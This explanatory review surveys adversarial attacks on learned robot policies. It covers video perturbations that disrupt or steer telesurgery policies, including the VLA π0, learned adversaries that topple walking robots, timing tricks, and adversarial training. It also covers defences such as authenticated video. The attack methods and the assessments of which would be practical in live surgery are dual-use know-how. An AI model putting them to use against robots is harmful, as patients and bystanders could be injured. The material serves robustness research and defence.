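In telesurgery, a surgeon at a console operates a robot at another site over a network. In 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a leased private line, and more recent trials have used commercial 5G and fibre connections. Researchers hope that learned policies will take over repetitive parts of such operations under a surgeon's supervision, although no clinic uses them yet. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what such a policy does when an attacker alters the video on its way from the camera. The attacker changes the whole image slightly so that the supervising surgeon won't notice, whereas anyone in the room could see a printed patch.

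### The robot, the tasks and the missing budget

All of the study's trials used a physical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a common surgical robot. It worked on phantoms (imitation tissue). In the debridement task, which imitates removing dead tissue from a wound, the gripper had to pick up a piece of foam from a soft surface and drop it into a container. In the suturing task, it had to push a needle into a raised wound. An experienced operator recorded 80 demonstrations of debridement and 100 of suturing.

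Jin and colleagues trained three policies on these recordings. The Action Chunking Transformer (ACT) computes a chunk of movements in one pass, Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a movement, and π0 is the flow-matching VLA from the patch experiments. Each policy receives one 224 by 224 pixel colour image and the arm's joint readings, and outputs seven numbers for the arm, wrist and jaw. The attacker alters only the image. The paper describes an attack on an endoscope's video, but its experiments used a camera mounted outside the phantom, so the results don't cover the view from inside a body.

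The paper reports 620 trials. Its main comparison uses 480 of them, with ten trials for each combination of three policies, two tasks and eight conditions. Ten trials are enough to distinguish nine successes from none, but a difference as large as nine against six would arise by chance about three times in ten.

Jin and colleagues limit the size of their perturbations with a budget $\varepsilon$ but don't state its value. This is a serious gap, because an attack's strength depends heavily on the budget. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), for example, found that failure rates rose steadily with the budget, and at 8/255 the attacked VLAs failed nearly every task in several benchmark suites. The best substitute in the telesurgery study is structural similarity (SSIM), a score that equals 1 when two images are identical. In the debridement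 trials, images with random noise scored 0.96 to 0.97 against the clean ones, and those from the two budget-limited attacks scored 0.94 to 0.97. The noise was therefore about as visible as those attacks, which makes it a fair control.

### A prepared perturbation and a new one for every frame

A disruptive attack aims to make the policy's action $a'$ as different as possible from the action $a$ it would take on the clean image. A steering attack aims to pull $a'$ towards $a + b$, where $b$ is an offset the attacker chooses for each joint. In both cases, the loss $L(o, \delta)$ is low when the perturbation $\delta$ achieves the attacker's aim on the observation $o$.

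One attacker prepares a single perturbation from the set $D$ of recorded demonstrations and adds it to every image during the operation. The other waits for each new observation $o_t$ and computes a perturbation for that observation alone:

$$\delta^{\text{fixed}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{o\in D} L(o,\delta) \qquad\qquad \delta_t = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ L(o_t,\delta)$$

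The frame-by-frame attacker solves the problem on the right approximately, with projected gradient descent.

A perturbation prepared in advance has to be a compromise between frames. Suppose a policy reads only two pixels. In one frame, brightening either pixel moves the gripper one unit to the left. In the next, brightening the first pixel still moves it one unit left, but brightening the second moves it one unit right. A fixed pattern that brightens both pixels shifts the gripper two units in the first frame and not at all in the second. An attacker who recomputes the pattern for each frame shifts it two units in both.

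Jin and colleagues also built an attack that combines features of both. They trained a small network on the recorded data to output a perturbation for any image in a single pass. Training sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and only penalises images that don't look like the original with a different brightness, contrast or gamma (the curve that relates stored values to displayed brightness). The perturbations are therefore unbounded and easier to see, with SSIM scores between 0.68 and 0.90 in debridement.

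### Success rates on the surgical robot

The table shows the success rates in debridement.

| Images that the policy received | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Random noise | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Disruptive, prepared perturbation | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Disruptive, frame by frame | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Disruptive, generator | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Steering, prepared perturbation | 80% | 50% | 30% |
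| Steering, frame by frame | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Steering, generator | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Random noise had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the pattern of the changes rather than from slightly worse images. The frame-by-frame attack and the generator stopped all three policies. The prepared perturbation stopped π0 completely, but ACT and Diffusion Policy still worked about half the time. With ten trials, the prepared perturbation's effect on ACT could be due to chance.

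Jin and colleagues report that suturing was more vulnerable than debridement because a small error in direction misaligns the needle, which may then pierce only one side of the wound or snap. Overall, they report an average fall in success of 61 percentage points. They also report an average fall of 67% for π0 under the disruptive attacks, but their tables show a fall of about 57 points.

### Steering is harder than disruption

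Jin and colleagues measured steering as the change in the targeted joint's movement in the chosen direction, as a percentage of the original movement. In debridement, the prepared perturbation produced a change of 0.2% to 0.7%. The frame-by-frame attack produced a change of 0.8% on ACT, but it pushed the joint slightly the wrong way on Diffusion Policy (−1.1%) and π0 (−0.6%). This attack made nearly every run fail without steering the joint as intended, so a low success rate in the steering rows of the table is not evidence of steering.

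The generator produced larger shifts, at 4.6% on ACT, 1.9% on Diffusion Policy and 3.1% on π0. These are small, but they recur at every step and can add up. The project page for the study's first version, *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, has videos in which the attacked gripper drags the fragment over the wound or pushes the needle too deep. The generator probably did better because it was allowed more visible change, so the comparison doesn't show that a generator works better at equal visibility.

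### Computing time

The prepared perturbation takes 0.1 milliseconds to apply to an image, and the generator needs 4 to 14 milliseconds in debridement. The frame-by-frame attack took 84 milliseconds per image against ACT, 3.1 seconds against π0 and 4.6 seconds against Diffusion Policy in disruptive mode. Jin and colleagues say the time grows with model size. But π0 is a much larger network than a typical Diffusion Policy and took less time, so the number of refinement steps the attacker has to differentiate through probably matters too.

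A video feed that lags by three to five seconds at every step would alarm any surgeon. The frame-by-frame attack reduced the success rates of π0 and Diffusion Policy to zero, but presumably only because the robot waited while the attacker computed. These results therefore show how vulnerable the policies are, but not that the attack would work in a live operation. The attack on ACT is fast enough to be a practical concern.

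Faster versions exist, such as the attention-guided attack on VLAs, which takes about 0.06 seconds per iteration and does well with six iterations, or about 0.36 seconds per image. The attacker also doesn't have to alter every camera frame if the policy outputs action chunks, because it then reads a new image only when it needs a new chunk. OpenVLA-OFT outputs eight movements at a time and executes 20 per second, so it reads an image every 0.4 seconds, which would be just enough time for a 0.36-second attack.

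### Earlier work on timing

Attacks on game-playing policies in 2017 already showed that an attacker can leave most frames alone. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, illustrate this with Pong. While the ball is far from the paddle, a wrong move costs nothing. When the ball is about to arrive, one wrong move loses the point. To find such moments, the attacker compares the probabilities of the policy's most and least preferred actions:

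$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

If $c$ exceeds a threshold, the attacker perturbs the image to make the policy choose its least preferred action. In five Atari games, this did as much harm as attacking every frame while perturbing only a quarter as many. A second attack aimed to steer the policy into a chosen situation. It used a video-prediction model to plan a sequence of actions, then perturbed the images to induce them one by one, and it reached its target more than 70% of the time.

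*Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) shows the same idea working on a simulated robot arm. The arm earned 30.2 points without interference and 22.8 when the disturbances came at random moments. It earned 5.2 with Lin and colleagues' timing rule and 4.2 with a refined rule. The disturbances included blanked-out sensor readings as well as adversarial ones, so the experiment tests timing rather than subtle changes to images. The paper states a cap of 40 disturbances per run only for the random baseline, so the timed attacks may have used a different number.

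Lin and colleagues' rule can't be applied directly to the surgical policies because it needs a probability for each action in a list, and ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0 output continuous movements without probabilities. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes an alternative, the Critical Point Attack, in which the attacker builds a model to predict what will happen next and uses it to estimate the damage from each possible attack. For suturing, a simpler signal might be enough to time the attack, such as the moment when the needle touches the tissue, but Jin and colleagues attacked every image the policy read and did not test this.

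### Earlier work on reusing a perturbation

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who computes a perturbation from the opening frames of a run and adds it to all later ones. This attacker needs no recorded dataset and has to do the expensive computation only once. In a driving simulator, with a budget of 0.05 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the policy earned these rewards over 500 frames:

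| Attack | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 571.4 |
| Random noise after frame 10 | 581.7 |
| New perturbation for every frame (white-box) | 5.8 |
| One perturbation from the first 10 frames, reused (white-box) | 8.6 |

Reuse barely weakened the attack here, probably because consecutive frames from a moving car look alike. The choice of frames also mattered. In a black-box version, Pan and colleagues computed the perturbation from only a fifth of the first 60 frames. The reward fell to 30 when they used the frames in which the policy's estimated values for its possible actions differed most, but only to 303 when they used those in which the values differed least.

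Reusing a perturbation was less reliable in other simulations. For a simulated running robot with a budget of 0.005, the reused perturbation did not lower the score (8,264 points, against 8,257 without an attack), while computing a new one for every frame lowered it to 6,174. Doubling the budget made both attacks effective. The prepared perturbation stopped only one of three policies on the surgical robot. Pan and colleagues tested an attack on a real robot, but with a printed patch.

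### Damage that outlasts the attack

A short attack can also be enough because clean images don't undo what the robot has already done. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured this in simulation on the long tasks of LIBERO. They digitally inserted an EDPA patch into the input images of OpenVLA-OFT, then removed it and let the same policy continue on clean images for its remaining steps. They counted time from when the patch began to change the policy's actions more than a random patch would. When they removed the patch at that point, the policy still completed 77.9% of the tasks. When they removed it one action chunk later, the policy completed 70.7%, and when they removed it five chunks (two seconds) later, only 36.2%.

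Wu and colleagues ran controls to test whether any two seconds of bad movements would have the same effect. In one, they added errors to the policy's actions that were as large as those the patch caused but pointed in random directions, and the policy completed 89.9% of the tasks. In another, the errors kept the same random direction throughout, and it completed 87.0%. The closed loop can therefore correct random errors of this size, but not those an attacker chooses. An attacker who picks the right two seconds needs to alter only five images per camera, one per chunk. Nobody has yet repeated this on hardware, where a snapped needle or torn tissue would make recovery even harder.

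### What access the attack requires

The frame-by-frame attacker needs the policy's weights to compute gradients, a way to read and replace each image before it reaches the policy, and enough computing power to finish in time. The first version of the telesurgery study tested no defence. The revised version tests JPEG compression and adversarial training, two ways to make the policy tolerate altered images. Ordinary security measures can keep altered images from reaching the policy.

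Keeping the weights secret is the least dependable of these, because the robot may run a published VLA, and if it doesn't, an attacker can work from a substitute model. Jin and colleagues computed perturbations on ACT and applied them to π0 in suturing. The prepared perturbation transferred poorly, but the generator's disruptive attack still worked. That attack transferred much less well from debridement to suturing, so an attacker without the weights would at least want recordings of the task being attacked.

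Encrypting the video stops an outsider from reading the images, as the frame-by-frame attacker and the generator both need to do. Encryption alone doesn't guarantee that nobody has changed the images, so the sender also has to authenticate the video by attaching to each frame a short code computed from the frame and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code and discards any frame that doesn't match, even if only one pixel has changed. This blocks all three attacks on the network, including the prepared perturbation, which the attacker can add without seeing the image. These are standard techniques, but developers have not always used them. Popular Science's *Robots Used In Long-Distance Surgery Can Easily Be Hacked* describes an earlier test in which the surgeon's video link was publicly accessible. The researchers who found this recommended encryption, software more sensitive to altered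 data and closer monitoring of the network.

Monitoring can also catch the slower attacks. If each frame carries an authenticated time stamp, the receiver can reject frames that arrive late, including those altered by an attack that takes three seconds per image. This check would probably not catch the generator, which adds only a few milliseconds, a small delay compared with the normal variation in network delay.

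The attack by Jin and colleagues is most relevant where the policy runs remotely and receives unauthenticated video. If the policy instead runs on a computer beside the patient and reads the camera through a cable, the images never cross the network. An attacker would then have to break into that computer or the camera, and someone who controls the robot's computer could probably send movement commands directly. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot do this.

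## A walking robot attacked, retrained and attacked again

Unlike the surgical policies, which worked mainly from camera images, a legged robot's controller relies heavily on readings from the robot's own body, such as joint angles and tilt. Its most serious failure is a fall. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second neural network to topple a four-legged robot, retrained the walking controller on the resulting attacks and then attacked it again. The attack on the retrained controller is the most informative part of the study, because a controller can look safe when testers reuse the attacks it was retrained on.

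Shi and colleagues attacked two controllers for ANYmal, a walking robot that weighs roughly 50 kilograms. Both controllers were trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The blind controller is a small network that receives 48 numbers describing the robot's command, tilt, speed and joints at one moment. The competition controller also receives some recent history and 208 measurements of terrain height. A team used it to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves, and it rarely falls in the field.

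### What the adversary may disturb

Shi and colleagues looked for disturbances that a robot might plausibly meet at work, and they gave the adversary three channels:

- **Commands.** An operator or a navigation program tells the robot how fast to walk and turn. Against the competition controller, the adversary could issue commands of up to 0.5 metres per second forwards, backwards or sideways, and turns of up to 0.5 radians per second.
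- **Observations.** The adversary could falsify only the robot's estimate of its own tilt. Shi and colleagues left the joint readings alone because modern joint sensors have negligible errors. The tilt estimate does not, and its error reached almost 3° when they checked it against motion capture on flat indoor ground.
- **Pushes.** The adversary could apply forces that the controller doesn't observe. It pushed the blind controller's robot on the body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, and it pushed the competition controller's robot on the feet to imitate stumbling and slipping.

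In the attack on the competition controller, each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its limit per 0.02-second step, so a false command needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its maximum. These limits restrict the attacker as the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ does for images. However, a push acts on the robot's body and not on the network's inputs, so pushing alone isn't an evasion attack.

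The study treats the adversary mainly as a testing tool. A real attacker would need access to the robot's software to falsify the tilt estimate. An attacker who controls the commands has simpler ways to wreck a robot, such as walking it off a ledge.

### Training the adversary

The adversary is itself a policy. At each step it reads the same observations as the walking controller and outputs a disturbance. Shi and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning to maximise

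$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\big)\Big] - \lambda \prod_i \|\theta^i_{\text{adv}}\|_\infty$$

The term $-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ subtracts one point from the adversary's reward for every step on which the robot hasn't failed. Falls are rare at the start of training, so this term alone gives little guidance. The auxiliary reward $r_t^{\text{aux}}$ therefore grows when the body tips or shakes, or when a joint motor exceeds its torque limit.

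The last term keeps the attack smooth. Without it, the adversary learned to jump between the largest positive and largest negative disturbance, which real sensor errors rarely do. $\theta^i_{\text{adv}}$ holds the weights of the adversary's $i$-th layer, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit. The product of these norms limits how fast the output can change with the input. If two layers have norms of 3 and 2, changing every input by 0.01 can move the output by at most 0.06.

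Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler, zero-sum design that rewarded the adversary for lowering the walking controller's own reward, but it failed to topple the robot. A fall ends the run, so the controller collects no further penalties, but it keeps collecting them if the robot staggers on. The adversary therefore learned to make the robot walk badly. With the proposed reward, the adversary succeeded after 240 training iterations, or after 650 without the terms for tipping and shaking.

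### Scripted pushes and learned ones

Engineers usually test a robot's balance with pushes that they fix or draw at random beforehand. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes a test method that the standards body ASTM is developing, in which a 500-gram steel ball swings from a set height into a standing robot. Shi and colleagues ran four simulated tests of this kind on the blind controller, applying a random constant push, a random push every two seconds, a maximum-strength push in a random direction every two seconds, and a random impact. The robot did not fall in 1,000 trials, but the learned adversary toppled it every time.

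No falls in 1,000 trials means, with 95% confidence, that such pushes topple this robot less than about 0.3% of the time. This bound applies only to pushes drawn in the same way. Suppose a fall requires ten pushes in a row, each from the correct 90° range of directions. Random pushes would produce that sequence about once in a million attempts ($4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$), but an adversary that sees the robot's state can choose the correct direction each time.

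Timing may account for much of the adversary's advantage. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a push test on simulated humanoids. The testers started all the robots together and pushed them after the same delay, so every push came at the same point in the stride. A sideways push that changed the robot's speed by 0.5 metres per second toppled 88% of the robots, but one of 2.0 metres per second from the same side toppled only 50%. When the testers drew each robot's push time at random from a one-second window, 3% of the walking robots fell at 0.5 metres per second and 47% at 2.0, pooled over four directions. A weak push at a bad moment can evidently do more harm than a strong one at an average moment. The fixed delay also made the robots look much weaker on one side than the other, a difference that vanished with random timing.

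Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple a simulated robot run by the blind controller. The volunteers used joysticks to push the robot with up to 100 newtons and send it false commands for sideways movement and turning. Three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary restricted to five outputs per second, without joint readings, needed 1.38 seconds. The comparison understates what a determined person could do, because five minutes is short, but it suggests that testing by hand misses weaknesses.

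*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a physical test on a wheeled robot. The attacker learned a substitute policy from recorded runs and used it to alter the encoded camera and motion data that the real controller received. The robot left its track in 17 of 19 runs. Random changes with the same budget caused no exits in five runs, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs.

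Claims of robustness still often rest on scripted tests. *SafeMind* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot's controller never failed in 200 runs each of 50-newton pushes, sudden loss of friction, 300 milliseconds without perception and 10-centimetre drops. The paper calls these disturbances rare and adversarial, but they are scripted. Given Shi and colleagues' result, a controller could pass all 800 runs and still fall every time under a learned adversary with similar limits.

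### Three stages on the blind controller

Shi and colleagues commanded the simulated robot to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second during the first attack, the retraining and the second attack. They withheld half of the sideways pushes from the adversary that supplied the training data.

| Stage | Pushes allowed (up to 100 N per axis) | Controller | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: attack | along the walking direction, and to one side only | original | the robot falls |
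| 2: repair | the pushes learned in stage 1 | fine-tuned on those pushes | a controller hardened against the stage 1 adversary |
| 3: renewed attack | along the walking direction, and to both sides | fine-tuned | the robot falls again |

In stage 3, the new adversary mostly pushed towards the side that stage 1 had excluded, which suggests that the repaired side had become harder to exploit. Shi and colleagues plot the forces but give no fall rates for the separate stages. They also don't report a new adversary confined to the stage 1 directions, which would have tested whether the repair held there.

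In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues measured the effect of retraining more directly. They trained a blind controller with random pushes, but only within 45° of the robot's forward and backward axis, so it had no practice with pushes from the side. An adversary toppled it with leftward pushes. After fine-tuning on those, the controller withstood larger leftward pushes but remained vulnerable to rightward ones, which a second adversary exploited. A second round of fine-tuning improved its resistance on both sides. They measured resistance by the smallest constant push that made the robot fall, so this final result doesn't show how the controller would fare against a third adversary.

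Both experiments leave the weakness in a place where a designer could have predicted it. ANYmal is nearly the same on its left and right, so a controller constrained to respond to mirrored situations with mirrored actions should carry a repair from one side to the other. Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025), in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, used such a constraint for a two-legged robot by adding this loss:

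$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{symmetry}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(S_a(\pi(o_t)),\ \pi(S_o(o_t))\big)$$

Here $S_o$ swaps left and right in the observation, $S_a$ swaps them in the action, and MSE is the mean squared error. The loss is zero when the policy's action for the mirrored observation is the mirror image of its original action. Adding this loss would probably have closed the gap in the three-stage experiment. It wouldn't help with a weakness that isn't the mirror image of one already repaired, such as a bad reaction to a trailing foot at the top of a staircase.

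### The competition controller, in simulation and on hardware

The competition controller was harder to topple. Within the limits that Shi and colleagues set, an adversary with only one channel failed, whichever it was, but any two channels were enough. On stairs in simulation, an adversary that could also see the terrain turned the robot towards the edge of a step and then made it fall there.

On the physical robot, the researchers used only false commands and false tilt readings, because they couldn't reproduce the simulated forces accurately. With tilt errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, and an early stop halted it before it hit the floor. With the errors scaled down to 2°, it stayed up. The simulation gave the same result at both sizes. The 3° errors are about as large as the estimator's ordinary peak error, so the danger lies in the sequence of errors and commands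 rather than their size. The paper shows individual hardware runs but gives no fall rate for them.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned this controller in simulation with all three channels active. In each run, the learned adversary had a 5% chance of replacing the usual random disturbances. They kept this chance low because an adversary that topples the robot too often teaches the controller to be over-cautious. They then trained a new adversary against the fine-tuned controller, and this time it failed. The real robot withstood tilt errors of up to 5° while an operator pushed it. It also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost it.

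The repair barely worsened the robot's ordinary walking. The table gives the change in average joint torque and in the error between its commanded and actual speeds.

| Terrain | Change in torque (Nm) | Change in speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.42 | +0.002 |
| Rough | −1.76 | −0.006 |
| Stairs | +0.26 | +0.008 |
| Random stones | −0.26 | +0.006 |

The largest increase in speed error was under one centimetre per second. Joint torque fell on two terrains and rose slightly on the other two, so the robot did not need a consistently more forceful gait to stay stable.

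### Patching one weakness and retraining on many

The renewed attack beat the blind controller and failed against the competition controller. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the networks, but the most notable difference is in the retraining. The blind controller was retrained against an adversary that could push to only one side, while the competition controller faced an adversary with every channel in its final form and kept its random disturbances for the other 95% of training. The three-stage result is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning on a known attack protects mainly against similar attacks, but it isn't evidence that retraining fails in general.

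The failed attack on the competition controller also does not prove that the controller has no weaknesses left. Each training run of the adversary settles on one way of causing a fall, and a run may find nothing because the search was poor. Shi and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee finding every weakness.

Another of their experiments compares random and adversarial training. They trained one controller without random pushes and another with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. They then trained an adversary against each and reduced its force limit until the robot stayed up. Training with random pushes raised the force needed to topple the robot, but an adversary limited to 100 newtons could still do it. Fine-tuning this second controller against its adversary raised the force needed again, even against a newly trained adversary. The gain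 was clearest on uneven ground.

Other teams have broadened the retraining by letting the attacker change along with the controller. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* trains a four-legged robot's controller together with a learned pushing force that depends on the robot's state at each moment. A constraint keeps the joint training stable by limiting the ratio of the controller's losses to the strength of the pushes.

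Maslennikov and colleagues instead alternated between training the robot's policy and training an adversary. They trained the walking policy of TopA, a 20-kilogram two-legged robot, for 1,000 iterations. They then froze it and trained an adversary for 200 iterations, froze the adversary and trained the policy for another 200, and repeated this cycle five times. In simulation, they applied constant forces of up to 30 newtons from many directions and measured how long the robot stayed up, with a cap of 10 seconds. Adversarial training raised the average from 8.48 to 9.71 seconds and made resistance more even across directions. In ordinary walking and turning where both versions stayed upright, the adversarially trained one used 5% to 12% more torque, a small penalty that Shi and colleagues didn't find. But Shi and colleagues' robot passed this sort of constant-push test 1,000 times before an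 adversary toppled it, so how well the retrained policy would resist a new adversary remains unknown.

The strongest confirmation comes from a full-size comparison on a humanoid. Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Keep on Going*, a 2026 conference paper, trained policies for the Unitree G1 to cross difficult terrain and imitate human movements. Their adversary pays a penalty for each step on which it attacks, so it learns to strike only at vulnerable moments. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), shows it leaving the robot alone on flat ground and striking as the robot starts up a staircase. It can falsify sensor and terrain readings, alter the policy's output and change the joint motors' response. Random disturbances and learned ones had the same limits in these simulated tests, which report how often the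 robot succeeded:

| Disturbance during the test | Trained without disturbances | Trained with random disturbances | Trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned adversary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |

The middle column shows the same result that Shi and colleagues found, but on a different robot body. A policy that succeeds in 94.4% of randomly disturbed runs fails every run against an adversary with the same limits. The 95.7% is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new adversary on the final policy. If they reused the one from training, the figure corresponds to stage 2 of the four-legged experiment, and there is no equivalent of stage 3.

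In their hardware tests, adversarial training also improved the humanoid's walking when no attacker was present. The robot walked on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, with 50 trials each. Average success was 65% after random training and 90% after adversarial training. The 40% improvement reported in the abstract is relative, and the absolute gain is 25 percentage points. Shi and colleagues saw little change in ordinary walking with the competition controller, perhaps because it was already very good. The humanoid's gain also depended on training with an adversary that attacked only some of the time. An adversary that attacked at every step produced policies that performed worse without disturbances than those from random training.

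A single adversary tends to find a single weakness, so a tester also needs several different attacks. Shi and colleagues changed the weights in the adversary's reward to get separate attacks that made the robot fall, hit its own leg or overload a knee motor. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) searches over terrains instead and keeps a collection of those on which a controller fails in different ways. It treats the controller as a black box, so it isn't limited to neural networks. Shi and colleagues' method isn't either, as they also toppled a simulated robot whose conventional controller plans its steps from a physical model.

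## Training a robot to withstand bounded perturbations

Shi and colleagues hardened their walking controllers by retraining them on attacks that a learned adversary had found. This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers train a policy on the worst perturbations they can find within a set limit. A policy trained this way often does its ordinary job less well, and this drawback is the main point of dispute.

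### The min-max objective

Ordinary training from demonstrations adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss over recorded pairs of an input $x_i$ and a correct action $y_i$. Adversarial training replaces each loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

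Training alternates between attacking the controller and adjusting its weights. For each small batch of inputs, the software runs a gradient attack such as PGD with the weights fixed, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. Training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, so many teams use the one-step gradient sign method instead. Both attacks only approximate the perturbation that maximizes the loss, so a stronger attack may still succeed after training.

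Adversarial training can hurt ordinary performance, as a linear policy shows. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and the loss is the absolute error, the worst perturbation under an L∞ bound adds exactly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. Suppose two policies estimate the distance to a cup. Policy A uses one strong input with weight 1 and is wrong by 1 centimetre on average. Policy B also uses faint cues in many pixels, so its absolute weights add up to 5, but it is wrong by only 0.5 centimetres on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the average worst-case error is $1 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.4$ centimetres for A and $0.5 + 0.4 \times 5 = 2.5$ centimetres for B. Adversarial training minimises this worst-case error, so it selects A, even though A's error is twice B's when nobody is attacking.

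### A smoothness penalty for control policies

A policy that learns by trial and error has no demonstrator to supply $y_i$. An alternative is to attack its observations while it practises, but this can ruin the training. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the observations of a simulated hopping robot on half of its training steps, its ordinary reward fell from 3,168 to 174. The policy generates its own training data, so one that keeps falling over probably sees too few successful attempts.

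Zhang and colleagues instead penalise the policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. They derive the penalty from the earlier bound on lost reward, which depends on the total variation distance between the action probabilities.

1. Total variation distance is hard to compute, so they replace it with an upper limit, $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
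2. Their policy outputs an average action $\mu(s)$ and adds Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance $\Sigma$. For two such distributions, $D_{KL}$ is half the squared distance between the averages, measured in units of the noise.
3. They take the worst case over the allowed false states $B(s)$ and add up the results over the states visited in training:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

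Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a false state shifts the average action by 0.05. Then $D_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}(0.05/0.1)^2 = 0.125$, and the action probabilities change by at most $\sqrt{0.0625} = 0.25$.

The developer adds the penalty $R$, multiplied by a constant, to the usual training loss. If the constant is too large, training can favour a policy that ignores its observations, because such a policy has a penalty of zero. The maximum in $R$ is also hard to find. Plain gradient steps that start at $\hat s = s$ never move, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the steps or compute an upper bound on the maximum and minimise that.

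On the hopping robot, the noisy version earned 3,523 without an attack, and the ordinary policy earned 3,168. Under the strongest of five attacks, they earned 1,403 and 734. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) builds on this model and alternates between training the policy and training its attacker, much as Maslennikov and colleagues later did with their two-legged robot.

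### Three kinds of error

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) examines where an adversarially trained policy makes its extra errors, which can matter more for a robot than how many it makes. The paper counts an output as an error if its loss exceeds a threshold $\eta$, and distinguishes three patterns of error.

- A transient error is a single input with a loss above $\eta$, while all other inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it have a loss below $\eta$. A robot might misread one camera frame and read nearly identical frames correctly.
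- A systematic error is a loss above $\eta$ on all of the data. An example is a robot that always steers too far to the left.
- A conditional error is a set of situations in which the average loss is above $\eta$, while the average over all other situations is below it. A robot might drive well except in narrow corridors.

They also generalise adversarial training. The usual method draws a small region around each training input and requires the correct output throughout it. Their version, safety-domain training, accepts any set of inputs $D_i$ together with a required output $z_i$, and minimises

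$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_i} L(\theta, x, z_i)$$

A safety domain could contain every laser scan with an obstacle less than 20 centimetres ahead, and the required output could be any command except driving forward. Training continues until the worst loss in every domain is at most a threshold $\tau$.

### Why the proof predicts them

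Lechner and colleagues prove that the expected loss inside the safety domains is no higher than the expected loss outside them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L \mid x \in \textstyle\bigcup D_i\big] \ \le\ \tau\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid x \notin \textstyle\bigcup D_i\big]$$

The left half follows from the stopping rule. The right half assumes that the training loss cannot fall below $\tau$ and that the loss on new data is at least as high as in training. The average loss over all situations is then at least $\tau$. Since the loss inside the domains is at most $\tau$, the loss outside must be high enough to bring the average up to at least $\tau$.

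So the network is worse outside the domains than inside, which is the pattern of a conditional error. The other two patterns are special cases, in which the set of bad situations has shrunk to a single point or grown to cover all the data. Ordinary adversarial training surrounds every training input with its own tiny domain, so Lechner and colleagues expect it to cause transient and systematic errors. A few large domains should cause conditional ones. They also argue that the extra errors lie close to the edges of the domains, since a network's behaviour on one input should not depend on training data far away. (The paper prints the distance condition with the inequality reversed, but its argument and experiment only make sense with "close".)

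The proof is weaker evidence against adversarial training than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that the network cannot fit ordinary data better than $\tau$, and that assumption already contains most of the conclusion. A large enough network might fit the data better, and then the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also compares one network's performance in two regions, rather than comparing an adversarially trained network with an ordinarily trained one. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether adversarial training makes the robot worse overall.

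### The robot that follows a person

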